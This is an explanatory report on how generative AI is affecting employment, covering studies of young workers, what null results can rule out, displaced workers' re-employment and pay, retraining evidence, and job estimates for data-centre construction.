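French law makes it costly to dismiss someone on a permanent contract, so one would expect French employers who need fewer people to adjust mainly by hiring less. Palladino and colleagues (2026) studied flows into and out of permanent contracts. According to Meng and Chen's summary, employers hired fewer young people into highly exposed jobs, but the number of young people's contracts that ended also fell.

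When hiring and departures both fall, their effects on employment partly cancel out. Suppose an employer normally hires 30 young people a year and loses 30. If hiring falls to 24 and departures fall to 26, hiring has dropped by a fifth, but the employer ends the year with only two fewer young workers. The effect would look large in a study of hiring and small in a study of employment.

Swedish law can create a gap between age groups even if AI plays no part, because employers who cut jobs for lack of work must generally dismiss their most recent recruits first. For example, an office might have 100 clerks, including ten under 26 who were nearly all hired in the past two years. If it cuts ten jobs, whether because of AI, high interest rates or a lost contract, most of the cuts could fall on the under-26s. Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), who used Swedish data on individual employers, therefore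 treat seniority rules as a rival explanation and don't accept an age gap alone as proof that technology replaced young workers.

Neither law explains the Danish result, since hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States. Seniority-based dismissals probably do not explain the American payroll findings either, because departures among young workers did not rise.

### What a null result can rule out

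A study that finds no significant effect shows only that the effect lies within its margin of error. How reassuring that is depends on how large the effect could have been, which Meng and Chen (2026) estimated from surveys of how much time people spend using AI in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use. Meng and Chen took as their benchmark the case in which employers turn all of the saved time into fewer jobs, which they call full conversion. They then checked whether the household survey could rule it out. Their model is

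change in ln(employment) = −*q* × (share of work time spent using AI)

where *q* measures how far employment falls for each unit of time spent using AI. At full conversion, *q* equals the time saved per hour of use, about 0.36. If the highest value of *q* consistent with the data is below that, the survey rules out full conversion.

They first re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison. On their assumptions, workers in the exposed occupations spent roughly 13 percentage points more of their time using AI than workers in the comparison group. Full conversion would have cut employment in the exposed group by about 4.6% relative to the comparison group. Employment in the exposed group actually grew 1.3% more, but the confidence interval runs from 5.0% less to 7.6% more, so the survey can't rule out the 4.6% fall. They did the same for a version of Chandar's comparison.

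| Comparison | Period | Estimated gap in employment growth | Largest fall not ruled out | Highest possible *q* | *q* at full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab | early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The null results rule out a relative fall of 10% in exposed employment, which would be far outside both confidence intervals. They are also consistent with AI having raised employment.

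Ordinary changes in the economy add to the difficulty. When Meng and Chen ran Chandar's comparison on data from 2015 to 2017, before any of these tools existed, employment in exposed occupations fell 3.9% relative to the rest, though the estimate was too imprecise to be distinguished from zero. Full conversion would have produced a fall of about the same size.

The calculation is fragile. It assumes that workers' time using AI rises across occupations in proportion to their measured exposure, but data for 22 broad occupational groups suggest that it rises much less steeply. If so, the surveys rule out even less. Meng and Chen also made several choices after seeing the results. In one version that allowed for earlier trends, the survey seemed to rule out full conversion until they ran more simulations. Because 0.39 is close to 0.36, a modest gain in precision could change the conclusion about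 the Budget Lab's comparison.

In the Danish study, encouragement from employers raised the share of workers who had ever used chatbots by about 35 percentage points. Users saved about 3% of their time, so workplaces that encouraged use saved about 1% more of their hours than others. The study's estimate for total employment has a 2% margin, so it can't rule out that these workplaces cut jobs by the full 1%. By Meng and Chen's calculation, the estimate for young workers does rule out cuts to their jobs equal to more than about a third of the time saved.

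### A job loss too small to detect

The Anthropic economists estimate that their method could detect a rise of about 1 percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to others'. If the exposed group's rate doubled, as the national rate did in the Great Recession, it would rise from 3% to 6%, and the method should detect that. But it could miss a smaller rise in which many people still lost their jobs.

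The most exposed quarter of American workers is about 40 million people. If one in every 1,000 of them lost their job to AI each month, that would be 40,000 job losses a month, more than employers attributed to AI in May 2026, the record month in Challenger's count.

Meng and Chen estimate that about 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month because they find work or stop looking. If 1 extra person in every 1,000 exposed workers became unemployed each month, there would be 1 extra unemployed person after the first month, 1.55 after the second (0.55 still unemployed plus 1 new) and 1.85 after the third. The number would level off at about 2.2 (1 ÷ 0.45), when as many of these extra people leave unemployment each month as join it.

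The unemployment rate in the exposed group would rise from 3.0% to about 3.2%, a fifth of the smallest rise the method can detect. After three years, AI would have caused about 1.4 million job losses.

Meng and Chen estimate that the unemployment gap rose by 0.21 points from November 2022 to January 2026, almost exactly the rise in this example. The confidence interval runs from −0.15 to +0.58, so the data are consistent with no effect and with one more than twice as large. The same calculation for 2015 to 2019 gives 0.31 points, so the estimate isn't evidence that AI caused the rise.

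The problem is worse for narrow age groups. Brookings notes that the household survey's sample is much smaller than ADP's, which limits what it can show about young workers at each level of exposure. A month's sample probably includes a few thousand employed people aged 22 to 25, and fewer than a thousand in any one fifth of occupations ranked by exposure. The ADP payroll study includes several hundred thousand young workers.

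### How both sets of findings can be right

Many of the studies with conflicting results measure different things. If a firm stopped recruiting graduates, the payroll study would detect it, but most unemployment studies would not. Jobs can also change without any change in headcount. For example, someone who used to write reports and now checks reports written by AI is still counted in the same job. Wang and colleagues found that employers were rewriting the tasks in the jobs they advertised, and the Danish workers also reported new tasks.

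The Danish finding is harder to reconcile with the American study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI. The studies may conflict partly because they define adopters differently. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the American study identified adopters from job adverts that asked for generative AI skills. A company that hires such specialists is probably rebuilding its work around AI, while many of the Danish employers had only encouraged staff to use a chatbot. Junior jobs could have fallen at the first kind of firm and held steady at the second.

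SIEPR cites a 2026 study from the expense-management company Ramp in which employment at American firms grew 10% in the two years after they adopted AI, mainly at those that spent the most on it per employee. Growing firms tend to buy more software, so the growth may have led to the spending.

The dates of the data matter because the technology has changed so much. The studies that find little effect stop at different points.

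| Study | Data end | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Chandar | early 2025 | At most small changes in exposed occupations |
| Brookings (Budget Lab) | August 2025 | Occupational mix broadly stable |
| Anthropic | published March 2026 | No clear rise in unemployment, but 14% fewer young people starting exposed jobs |
| SIEPR | 2026 | Unemployment up about equally in most and least exposed jobs |
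| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | No unusual rise in graduate unemployment |

The Danish records and Chandar's data predate the wide use of AI agents, and the Budget Lab's first 33 months cover at most the start of that period. These studies therefore mainly measure the effect of chatbots, which people use to help with their own work. The Budget Lab's researchers thought the larger risk to jobs would come when firms redesigned whole processes so that AI could carry them out. In Anthropic's 2025 data, 77% of the tasks that businesses ran by connecting their own software to Claude were automation, whereas about half of chatbot use involved people working with the model.

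Few of the studies that find little effect cover the AI agents in use in 2026, and those that do rely on the household survey. Fairlie and Wu found no rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Using the same survey, however, Meng and Chen found that young people's employment in exposed occupations began to fall behind in mid-2025, although the size of the gap depends heavily on how they aggregate the data.

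## What displaced workers do next

The harm a layoff does depends on how soon the person finds other work and what it pays. Every two years the US government adds questions about this to its household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports the latest results. It covers people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position, and reports what they were doing in January 2026.

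### Who was back in work

The bureau focuses on people who had held the lost job for at least three years. There were 3.3 million of them, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. Of the 108,000 who lost jobs in the information sector, about 77% were working again and 8% were unemployed, compared with 66% and 18% across all industries.

Displaced workers who had held their jobs for less than three years did much worse in the information sector. The bureau doesn't list them separately, but subtracting the longer-serving workers from its totals gives their results.

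| Lost job | Time in job | Displaced | Working | Unemployed | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 3 years or more | 108,000 | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| Information | Under 3 years | 97,000 | 55% | 31% | 14% |
| All industries | 3 years or more | 3,324,000 | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| All industries | Under 3 years | 4,121,000 | 69% | 20% | 11% |

The survey probably reached only 30 to 50 people in each of the information rows, so chance could explain much of the gap between them. If the gap is real, it is consistent with the payroll study, since workers with short tenure tend to be young.

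Timing also makes the sector's re-employment figures look better. Someone who lost a job in January 2023 had three years to find another before the survey, while someone who lost one in December 2025 had a few weeks. Information jobs disappeared fastest early in the period, so more of the sector's former workers had time to find new work.

Many developers and office staff work in other industries with higher unemployment among displaced workers. Among longer-serving displaced workers, 31% of those from professional and technical services, which include computer systems design, were unemployed, as were 27% of those from finance and insurance. For these two industries and information combined, the figure was 26%, against 16% for all other longer-serving displaced workers. Office workers seem to be having more trouble than others finding a new job, though the survey can't show whether AI is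 the reason.

The survey also misses many layoffs. It found 205,000 people displaced from information jobs over three years, but employers in the sector reported 219,000 layoffs in four months of 2026. Its definition leaves out people dismissed for poor performance, workers whose seasonal jobs ended and the self-employed. The survey also relies on people remembering, and choosing to report, a job they lost up to three years earlier.

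### How long the search takes

The bureau asks displaced workers how long they went without work, but its release reports only whether they had a job on the survey date. Unemployment-insurance claims are more timely. The California Policy Lab's tracker found persistently high claims from AI-exposed workers in information, though claims from such workers are most concentrated in finance and insurance, according to Claims Journal (2026).

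Claims are a poor measure of re-employment, however. A claim ends when someone finds work or when their benefits run out, and the records don't show what the next job is or what it pays. A rise in claims could mean that more people are losing jobs or that the same number are taking longer to find new ones.

The experience of Bill Matonte, a software engineer, illustrates the second possibility. After losing a job at JPMorgan, he needed six weeks to find one at Citigroup in early 2025. Citigroup laid him off in April 2026. He had started interviewing before the layoff, and by the middle of the year he had been interviewing for six months without an offer. This is a single case, and the longer search may reflect bad luck more than a change in his field.

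### Pay in the next job

In the January 2026 survey, about 49% of displaced workers who had found full-time work were earning at least as much as in their old jobs, down from 62% two years earlier.

For information workers the figure was about 60%, and nearly half of those who reported their pay were earning at least 20% more. This may be the least reliable number in the release, because it is probably based on about 15 people. Of the 82,000 longer-serving workers who had lost full-time information jobs and were working again, 64,000 had full-time jobs, 9,000 worked part time and 9,000 were self-employed.

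Matching the old salary is also a low standard for recovery. A hypothetical web producer earned $80,000 when she lost her job in early 2023 and earns $80,000 in her new one three years later. The survey counts her as recovered. If former colleagues who kept their jobs had raises of 4% a year, they now earn about $90,000, and the layoff has left her earning 11% less than they do.

Economists usually measure earnings losses in this second way, by comparing displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) draws on four of the best-known studies. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) used Pennsylvania's administrative records to follow workers with at least six years' service who left firms during mass layoffs in the early 1980s. About five years later, these workers were earning roughly 25% less than they otherwise would have. Couch and Placzek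 (2010) repeated the study in Connecticut in better economic times and found losses of about a third at first and 12% to 15% after six years.

Stevens (1997) found a smaller long-run earnings loss, of about 9%, and traced much of it to further job losses. Recent hires are often the first to be laid off in the next round of cuts. For older workers, the main risk is staying out of work. Chan and Stevens (2001) found that four years after losing a job at 55 or over, people were about 20 percentage points less likely to be employed than similar people who had kept theirs.

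These studies mostly concern factory closures and ordinary downturns, in which laid-off workers could usually look for the same kind of job elsewhere. If AI reduces demand for an occupation at every employer at once, similar work is harder to find and the losses could be larger. The research also leaves out people who were never hired, who seem to make up most of the shortfall among the young.

### Competition for the same openings

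A laid-off junior editor competes for jobs with new graduates, who also need work straight away, and with people who already have jobs and can wait for a better one.

Learning News' *External job moves slow as hiring thresholds rise* reports an analysis by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, which found that moves between employers by American white-collar workers had fallen sharply since 2022. Entry-level moves were about 40% below their 2019 level. When fewer employed people change jobs, displaced workers face fewer rivals for each vacancy, but fewer vacancies open up.

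Entry-level postings in New York also fell, by about 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026). Irwin and Brown's *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimated 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, gives milder national figures. In industries that use AI heavily, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while in the wider economy it was almost unchanged.

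If entry-level jobs normally make up 20% of an industry's adverts, a relative fall of 3% to 8% would bring them to between 18.4% and 19.4%. Employers in these industries have therefore shifted only slightly towards experienced staff. Beginners are also affected by the fall in the total number of adverts, which the share doesn't measure.

Some employers say they plan to hire more beginners or interns. Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Wiping Out Entry Level Jobs* lists IBM, Dropbox, Cloudflare and LinkedIn among them, and quotes Reddit's chief executive as saying the company will "go heavy" on new graduates. Like announced job cuts, these plans may not be carried out in full.

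### A worked example of matching

Economists often assume that the chance of finding a job depends on the number of vacancies per job seeker, and that it rises more slowly than that ratio. A common version uses the square root:

job-finding rate = *A* × √(vacancies ÷ job seekers)

where *A* measures how easily employers and applicants find each other. Suppose a city has 1,000 people looking for office work and 1,000 openings, and a quarter of the seekers find a job each month. *A* is then 0.25. Layoffs and a new class of graduates double the number of seekers, while employers cut openings by a fifth.

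| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Openings at any one time | 1,000 | 800 |
| Openings per seeker | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Chance of finding a job each month | 25% | 15.8% |
| Average search | 4 months | 6.3 months |
| People hired each month | 250 | 316 |

The ratio of openings to seekers falls by 60%, but the job-finding rate falls by only 37%, because it is proportional to the square root of that ratio and √0.4 is about 0.63. The average search in months is one divided by the monthly job-finding rate, so it becomes 58% longer.

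In the last row, hiring rises even though there are fewer openings. With more applicants, employers fill each opening faster, so 800 openings at any one time can produce more hires than 1,000 did. In office work, however, hiring has fallen. If employers hired a fifth fewer people, or 200 a month from a pool of 2,000 job seekers, only 10% of seekers would find a job each month and the average search would last ten months.

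The example assumes that all job seekers are equally likely to be hired. But an employer with 200 applicants for a junior post may choose a laid-off worker with five years' experience over a new graduate, so the laid-off worker's search gets a little longer and the graduate's gets much longer. The example also assumes that a person's chances stay the same throughout the search, but employers may pass over people who have been out of work for a long time. It also ignores the fact that some people give up looking, which makes the search easier for those who remain.

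British data suggest a milder squeeze. *A snapshot of entry level hiring in the UK*, published on the British government's website, reports that LinkedIn's index of labour-market tightness in knowledge industries was 0.65 to 0.70 in April 2026, where 1.0 is the level before the pandemic. If the index measures openings per job seeker, the square-root rule implies that the job-finding rate was 16% to 19% lower than before the pandemic and that searches took 20% to 24% longer. The index was near or above 1.0 in construction, retail and hospitality.

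The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026) counted 7.2 million openings across the American economy in June 2026, roughly one for each unemployed person. Many of these openings are in work that a former copy editor has never done.

Competition also limits what help for job seekers can achieve, since better applications can change who gets a job without adding jobs. Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested this in France, where a programme gave unemployed young graduates intensive help finding work. The researchers randomly varied the share of eligible people offered help in each of 235 areas to see what happened to those left out. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But the gain didn't last, and part of it came from eligible people who got no help becoming less likely to find work, especially where jobs were scarce.

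### If many people have to move at once

Levy Yeyati's model asks how much the speed of automation matters when the eventual amount is fixed. Some share of all work, *i*, will be automated in the end. Adoption, *a*, is the fraction of that share automated so far, and it follows an S-shaped curve whose steepness is *κ*. The flow of displaced workers each year is

displacement = *i* × *κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

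The rate of displacement is highest when adoption is half complete. Doubling *κ* doubles the peak rate and halves the length of the transition, but the total number of people displaced stays the same.

Displaced workers then have to retrain or otherwise adjust, and instructors, courses and counsellors can handle only so many at once. With *U* people waiting and a capacity of *Z* people a year, the number who complete the move each year is

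completions = *Z* × (1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *ρ* is the rate at which a person would finish if nobody else were in the queue. Suppose that capacity is 100,000 a year and that an uncrowded move takes a year on average, so *ρ* is 1. With 100,000 people waiting, about 63,000 a year get through. With 300,000 waiting, about 95,000 do. The queue has tripled, completions have risen by only half, and each person's chance of finishing in a given period has halved.

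Workers in the model weigh staying in the queue against leaving the labour force, for example by retiring early or claiming disability benefits. Longer queues make leaving more attractive. So do lower wages in the industries that absorb displaced workers, and a fast transition lowers those wages by sending many people there at once.

Levy Yeyati compares two transitions, one in which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual level and one in which it takes 4.4 years. The system can handle a flow of displaced workers equal to 2.625% of the workforce a year, which is the peak in the slower case. By the displacement formula, the flow in the faster case peaks at about 8.7%, more than three times that capacity. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% in the slower case and 26% in the faster one.

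AI would then have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2% for the faster transition to be worth its costs, or by 12% if the calculation counts only market output and puts no value on the time of people who stop working. Each extra person displaced at the peak of the slower transition also costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. A firm deciding when to automate has no reason to take that cost into account, so it may automate sooner than is good for everyone else.

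The model's flow of 2.625% of the American workforce is more than 4 million people a year, while the government's survey found about 2.5 million displaced a year from 2023 to 2025, for all reasons. The results depend on the assumed capacity. Across the capacities Levy Yeyati tried, the welfare threshold ranged from 3.4% to 9%. It was lower again at the tightest capacity, because so many people gave up even in the slow transition that speeding it up did less additional harm.

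These estimates probably overstate the costs for two reasons. First, they assume that every displaced worker has to pass through the queue, although a laid-off developer may take a similar job at another company. Second, they don't subtract time spent waiting from the rest of a worker's career, which, as Levy Yeyati acknowledges, can overstate lost lifetime earnings when the wait is long. The numbers are less certain than the general point that a labour market able to absorb a given number of displaced workers over 15 years could still cope badly if they all arrived within five.

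### Routes into other occupations

Changing occupation is common. A Brookings essay cites a McKinsey estimate that 8.6 million American workers did so between 2019 and 2022, more than half of them leaving food service, customer service and sales, office support or production. Many of these workers probably moved by choice, during a hiring boom.

The government's survey doesn't report how many displaced workers changed occupation, but career histories provide limited evidence. Revelio Labs, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), traced where call-centre workers in middle-income countries went after leaving. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Those jobs are also among the most exposed to AI, so some of these people may have to move again. In the older American research, repeated job loss accounted for much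 of the lasting damage.

In *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and its partner RAISE US argue that AI is also "opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them". RAISE US has an interest in that conclusion. It is a non-profit that helps workers train for an economy with AI, and two dozen large companies and philanthropies back it, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

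Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, estimate how hard such moves would be. They expect about 11 million American workers in declining occupations to need a different one over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They then rate each possible move on four conditions:

- whether the new occupation is growing
- what share of its required skills the worker already has
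- whether the pay is as good
- how long it takes to get any licence the law requires

About one in seven of these workers, or 1.6 million, could move directly with little or no retraining. Almost half face what the report calls an "unpaved" route, with large skill gaps, lower pay or extra credentials to earn. The rest would need some new skills or have to take a pay cut. Employers ask for a credential in roughly 85% of growing jobs. Where the law requires the credential, only a change in the law can remove the barrier, but many credentials are simply employer preferences that employers could drop themselves.

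These are model estimates, and they describe clerks, shop workers and drivers more than developers or film editors. Over 70% of the declining jobs are in the lower two fifths of the pay scale. The estimates also rest on McKinsey's view that the economy will create more jobs (over 40 million) than automation removes (about 36 million). Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, is more pessimistic, expecting as many as 5.6 million fewer jobs by 2040. Both McKinsey and Hiring Lab see moving people between occupations as the main difficulty. Hiring Lab estimates that the mismatch between workers and openings will add 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

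### Who is best placed to move

Researchers use the term "adaptive capacity" for what helps a person through a job change. Manning and Aguirre (2026), working with colleagues at Brookings, scored 356 occupations on four of these factors: workers' savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, their age, and whether they live in places with many employers. Savings let people wait for a suitable job, and older workers have less time to recover the cost of retraining.

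Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to go together. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, including software developers, financial managers and lawyers. The two overlap because language models are good at the office work done by graduates, who tend to be well paid, have savings and live in cities. Allwork.Space's *The Workers Most Threatened by AI* (2026) describes many of the most exposed workers as among the best able to change roles.

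About 6.1 million people are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to move to other jobs. Most are in clerical jobs, such as secretaries, receptionists and office clerks, and about 86% are women. The displaced-worker survey supports this. Nearly 30% of longer-serving office and administrative staff who lost their jobs were unemployed in January 2026, compared with 18% of all displaced workers. Older workers also fared worse, as expected, with 57% of those aged 55 to 64 back in work compared with 73% of those aged 25 to 54.

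The survey fits the top of the ranking less well. Professional and technical services should be full of people with high adaptive capacity, yet 31% of the longer-serving workers displaced from the industry were unemployed. Some may be living on savings while they wait for a good offer. But the index also rates skills by how well they currently transfer to other occupations. If AI cuts hiring of developers, analysts and technical writers at the same time, being able to move between these jobs helps much less.

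Differences between workers in the same occupation may matter as much as differences between occupations. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) used the skills that 2.4 million American workers had listed on LinkedIn by 2022 to predict what happened to them from 2023 to 2025. It measured skill diversity as the effective number of fields a person's skills cover. Someone with 12 skills in one field scores 1, someone with six in each of two fields scores 2, and someone with nine in one field and three in another scores about 1.75.

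They then divided each person's score by the highest score among equally specialised people. If that maximum is 4, the three people in the example score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.44. Workers with higher relative scores were more likely to learn new skills, win promotion and move into occupations less exposed to AI. The researchers claim only that the score predicts these outcomes, not that broader skills cause them. Ambitious people may both collect skills and change jobs, although the researchers did allow for how often people had updated their profiles. Most people in the sample had not lost a job.

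### Whether retraining raises earnings

The best evidence on retraining AI-exposed workers comes from Hyman and colleagues (2025), who examined 1.6 million spells of US government-funded training from 2012 to 2023. They compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised earnings for people from highly exposed occupations, but by about a quarter less than for people from less exposed ones. Among the highly exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who took more general courses. Levy Yeyati cites the study for the view that formal training can help people move to other work.

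The gains came mainly from the most recent years in the data, when employers were short of staff. A certificate is worth more in those conditions, so the gains may be smaller now. The people in these programmes also earn less than a typical software developer, and those who choose to train may be more determined than those who only ask for help with job search.

Experiments avoid that last problem, and their results are mixed. In a national trial of the main federal programme, the US Department of Labor randomly offered some job seekers money for training on top of advice from a counsellor. Thirty months later they were earning no more than people offered only the advice. Some people in the advice-only group had found training elsewhere, which makes any benefit harder to detect.

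Programmes that train people for particular local employers have done better. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised trials of such programmes, in fields including health care and information technology. Participants earned 14% to 39% more in the year after finishing. The programmes screened applicants for ability and motivation, and most participants were low earners without degrees moving into better-paid work. A laid-off editor who was already well paid has less to gain. Some of the entry-level technology jobs these programmes trained people for are also now among the most exposed to AI.

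Training can also take years to pay off. Hyman (2018) estimated the effect of retraining on American workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition, using the fact that some government investigators approved applications more readily than others. Approved workers lost about $10,000 in pay while they studied, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than workers who were turned down. By then their yearly earnings were no higher. Their new skills had probably gone out of date, and AI could make that happen faster.

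## Data-centre construction and the skilled trades

People leaving office work might find jobs building the data centres that AI companies are paying for. According to Wolf Street, construction employment rose by 93,000 in the year to November 2026, to 8.37 million, while the information sector lost 109,000 jobs. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, concludes that the AI economy needs "fewer people at desks and more people with drills".

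### Why the two totals don't show absorption

Net changes in employment can't show whether contractors hired the people the information sector let go, because each is only the difference between hires and departures. Contractors hire several hundred thousand people in an ordinary month and lose nearly as many, so the gain of 93,000 is the net result of millions of moves. The recruits could be school leavers, immigrants or former shop workers. *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026) reports that openings, hires, quits and layoffs in construction were all higher than a year earlier.

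Gains and losses in other industries match just as closely. Over the same year, manufacturing gained 104,000 jobs while financial activities lost 103,000, and health care and social assistance gained 470,500. These totals give no more reason to think that laid-off web producers moved into construction than into health care. The information sector's loss may also be revised down to about 80,000 in February.

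The information and data-centre construction workforces are most alike in telecommunications. The information sector includes many people who install or repair telecoms equipment, and phone and cable companies have been cutting jobs. Fierce Network's *Meta is training up a new fiber workforce* describes data-centre companies and broadband operators competing for the same fibre technicians. A technician laid off by a cable company could probably start on a data-centre site with little retraining. Data-centre construction would then have absorbed a displaced information worker, but AI probably had little to do with the layoff.

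### What the spending pays for

Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, up 93.9% from a year earlier, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). Data centres account for more than two thirds of private spending on office construction, the category that includes them, up from 11% before the pandemic.

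The census figure covers the materials and labour for the buildings but, as Our World in Data notes, not the servers and storage inside them. Axios (2026) puts construction at roughly 20% of the full cost of a data centre. This matters for job estimates because the best-known rule for converting construction spending into jobs is based on building work and does not cover chips.

Associated Builders and Contractors (2026), a trade association of construction firms, estimates that each extra $1 billion a year of construction spending creates demand for about 3,450 construction workers. It derived the number from the past relationship between inflation-adjusted spending and construction payrolls.

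| | October 2025 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction, annual rate | $54.3 billion | $105.2 billion | $50.9 billion |
| Jobs at 3,450 per $1 billion | 187,000 | 363,000 | 176,000 |

Higher prices account for some of the increase in spending. KPMG's note *Construction spending sinks overall* (2026) reports that the cost of construction inputs other than labour rose 7.2% in the year to July. If data-centre builders faced the same rise, the real increase in spending was about $44 billion, and the rule gives about 151,000 extra jobs.

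Applying the rule to the technology companies' whole investment budgets would badly overstate the number of jobs. The largest of them plan to spend more than $800 billion this year, according to KPMG. At 3,450 jobs per billion, that would come to 2.8 million jobs, equal to a third of the American construction workforce.

### Testing the rule

The rule can be checked against the past year, since both spending and employment are known. The spending figures below come from the Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026), and the last column shows each change in spending multiplied by 3,450 jobs per billion dollars.

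| Type of construction | September 2025 | September 2026 | Change | Jobs the rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | $944 billion | $861 billion | −$83 billion | −287,000 |
| Office, including data centres | $122 billion | $162 billion | +$41 billion | +140,000 |
| Power | $172 billion | $192 billion | +$19 billion | +66,000 |
| Manufacturing plants | $205 billion | $170 billion | −$35 billion | −120,000 |
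| Everything else | $803 billion | $801 billion | −$2 billion | −6,000 |
| Total | $2,246 billion | $2,186 billion | −$60 billion | −206,000 |

Construction employment grew by 1.3%, or about 107,000 jobs, over those 12 months, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026). The rule predicted a loss, and was off by more than 300,000 jobs. The error is larger after adjusting for inflation, as the association's method requires, because real spending fell by about $207 billion, which implies a loss of more than 700,000 jobs under the rule.

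Most of the error is in housing, where builders and their contractors cut only about 40,000 jobs, a seventh of what the rule predicts. Builders may keep their crews through a slump, and the spending figures leave out a good deal of repair work. Whatever the reason, a rule this inaccurate over one year can't support a precise estimate for one kind of building.

The rule of 3,450 jobs per $1 billion works better as a rough average, since construction has about 3,800 jobs for every $1 billion of yearly spending. Data centres could still be well below the average, because generators, cooling plant and electrical gear take a large part of the budget. If they need half as much labour per dollar as the rule assumes, the extra spending would support between 75,000 and 88,000 more jobs than a year ago, instead of 151,000 to 176,000.

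The payroll data are consistent with any figure in that range. If construction gained 93,000 jobs overall while housing construction lost about 40,000, the rest of the industry gained roughly 130,000. Factory construction was shrinking at the same time, so data centres could have added more than 130,000. Without them, construction employment would probably have been flat or falling, though some of their workers would have found other building jobs.

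Single projects give an even looser check. *The DATA CENTER Surge*, from the electricians' union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), describes Meta's 4-million-square-foot site in Louisiana. The budget was nearly $10 billion when the union wrote, and Meta expected 5,000 construction jobs. If the whole budget went on building work over four years, the 3,450 rule would give about 8,600 jobs. If only the usual fifth did, it would give about 1,700. Meta's figure falls between the two and may be for the busiest month.

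Construction Owners, a trade publication, reports a Maryland Tech Council estimate of one construction job for every 275 square feet of new data-centre space. That would mean about 14,500 jobs at Meta's Louisiana site, which is nearly three times Meta's figure and a worse match than the previous ratio. The estimate may count a job that lasts three years as three jobs. The council also represents technology businesses in a state where data centres are controversial.

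### Temporary sites and permanent staff

A data centre needs few people once it opens. Meta's American data centres have supported more than 30,000 skilled trade jobs and 5,000 operational roles since 2010, according to Converge Digest. Meta has 27 of these data centres running or under construction, so the permanent jobs average about 185 a site, or somewhat more if the unfinished sites are excluded. The 30,000 trade jobs are a total over about 16 years, and far fewer people would have been working in them in any one year.

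Many of the permanent jobs belong to the information sector itself, under data processing and hosting, where employment has fallen during the building boom.

An electrician who finishes one site can move to the next, so temporary work can still make a long career. But the number of construction jobs depends on how much companies spend each year, not on how many data centres already exist. If spending stayed at $105 billion a year, construction would keep the jobs it has gained but add no more. If spending fell by half, about half of those jobs would disappear, even if every finished data centre kept running.

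### Local opposition

Residents object to data centres because of water use, noise and higher electricity bills. According to a report cited by KPMG, developers cancelled 25 projects in December 2025 and January 2026 because of opposition and other obstacles. By September, KPMG was reporting that three quarters of voters did not want a data centre in their community, and that Texas, Pennsylvania and Ohio were among the states increasing their scrutiny. In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire.

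None of this has slowed spending so far. Axios suggests that the backlash may have sped it up, presumably because developers want to break ground before the rules tighten. Anirban Basu, ABC's chief economist, told Peck that approved projects would keep the boom going for "the next few quarters". KPMG's economist sees the greater risk from 2028, when projects that are now looking for sites and grid connections would be under construction.

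### Who says there is a shortage

The figure that appears most often is an estimate by Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC) that construction had to attract 349,000 net new workers in 2026. ABC's model, described in *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds*, combines expected spending with current job openings, industry unemployment and expected retirements. Most of the 349,000 would replace people who retire (Fortune, 2026), so the figure doesn't measure growth caused by AI. ABC expected the industry to need fewer workers than in recent years.

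The estimate also depended on spending forecasts that turned out too high. ABC assumed that construction spending would grow very modestly in 2026, but in the first nine months it was 2.9% below its 2025 level. By the association's own method, the industry should have needed fewer than 349,000 new workers.

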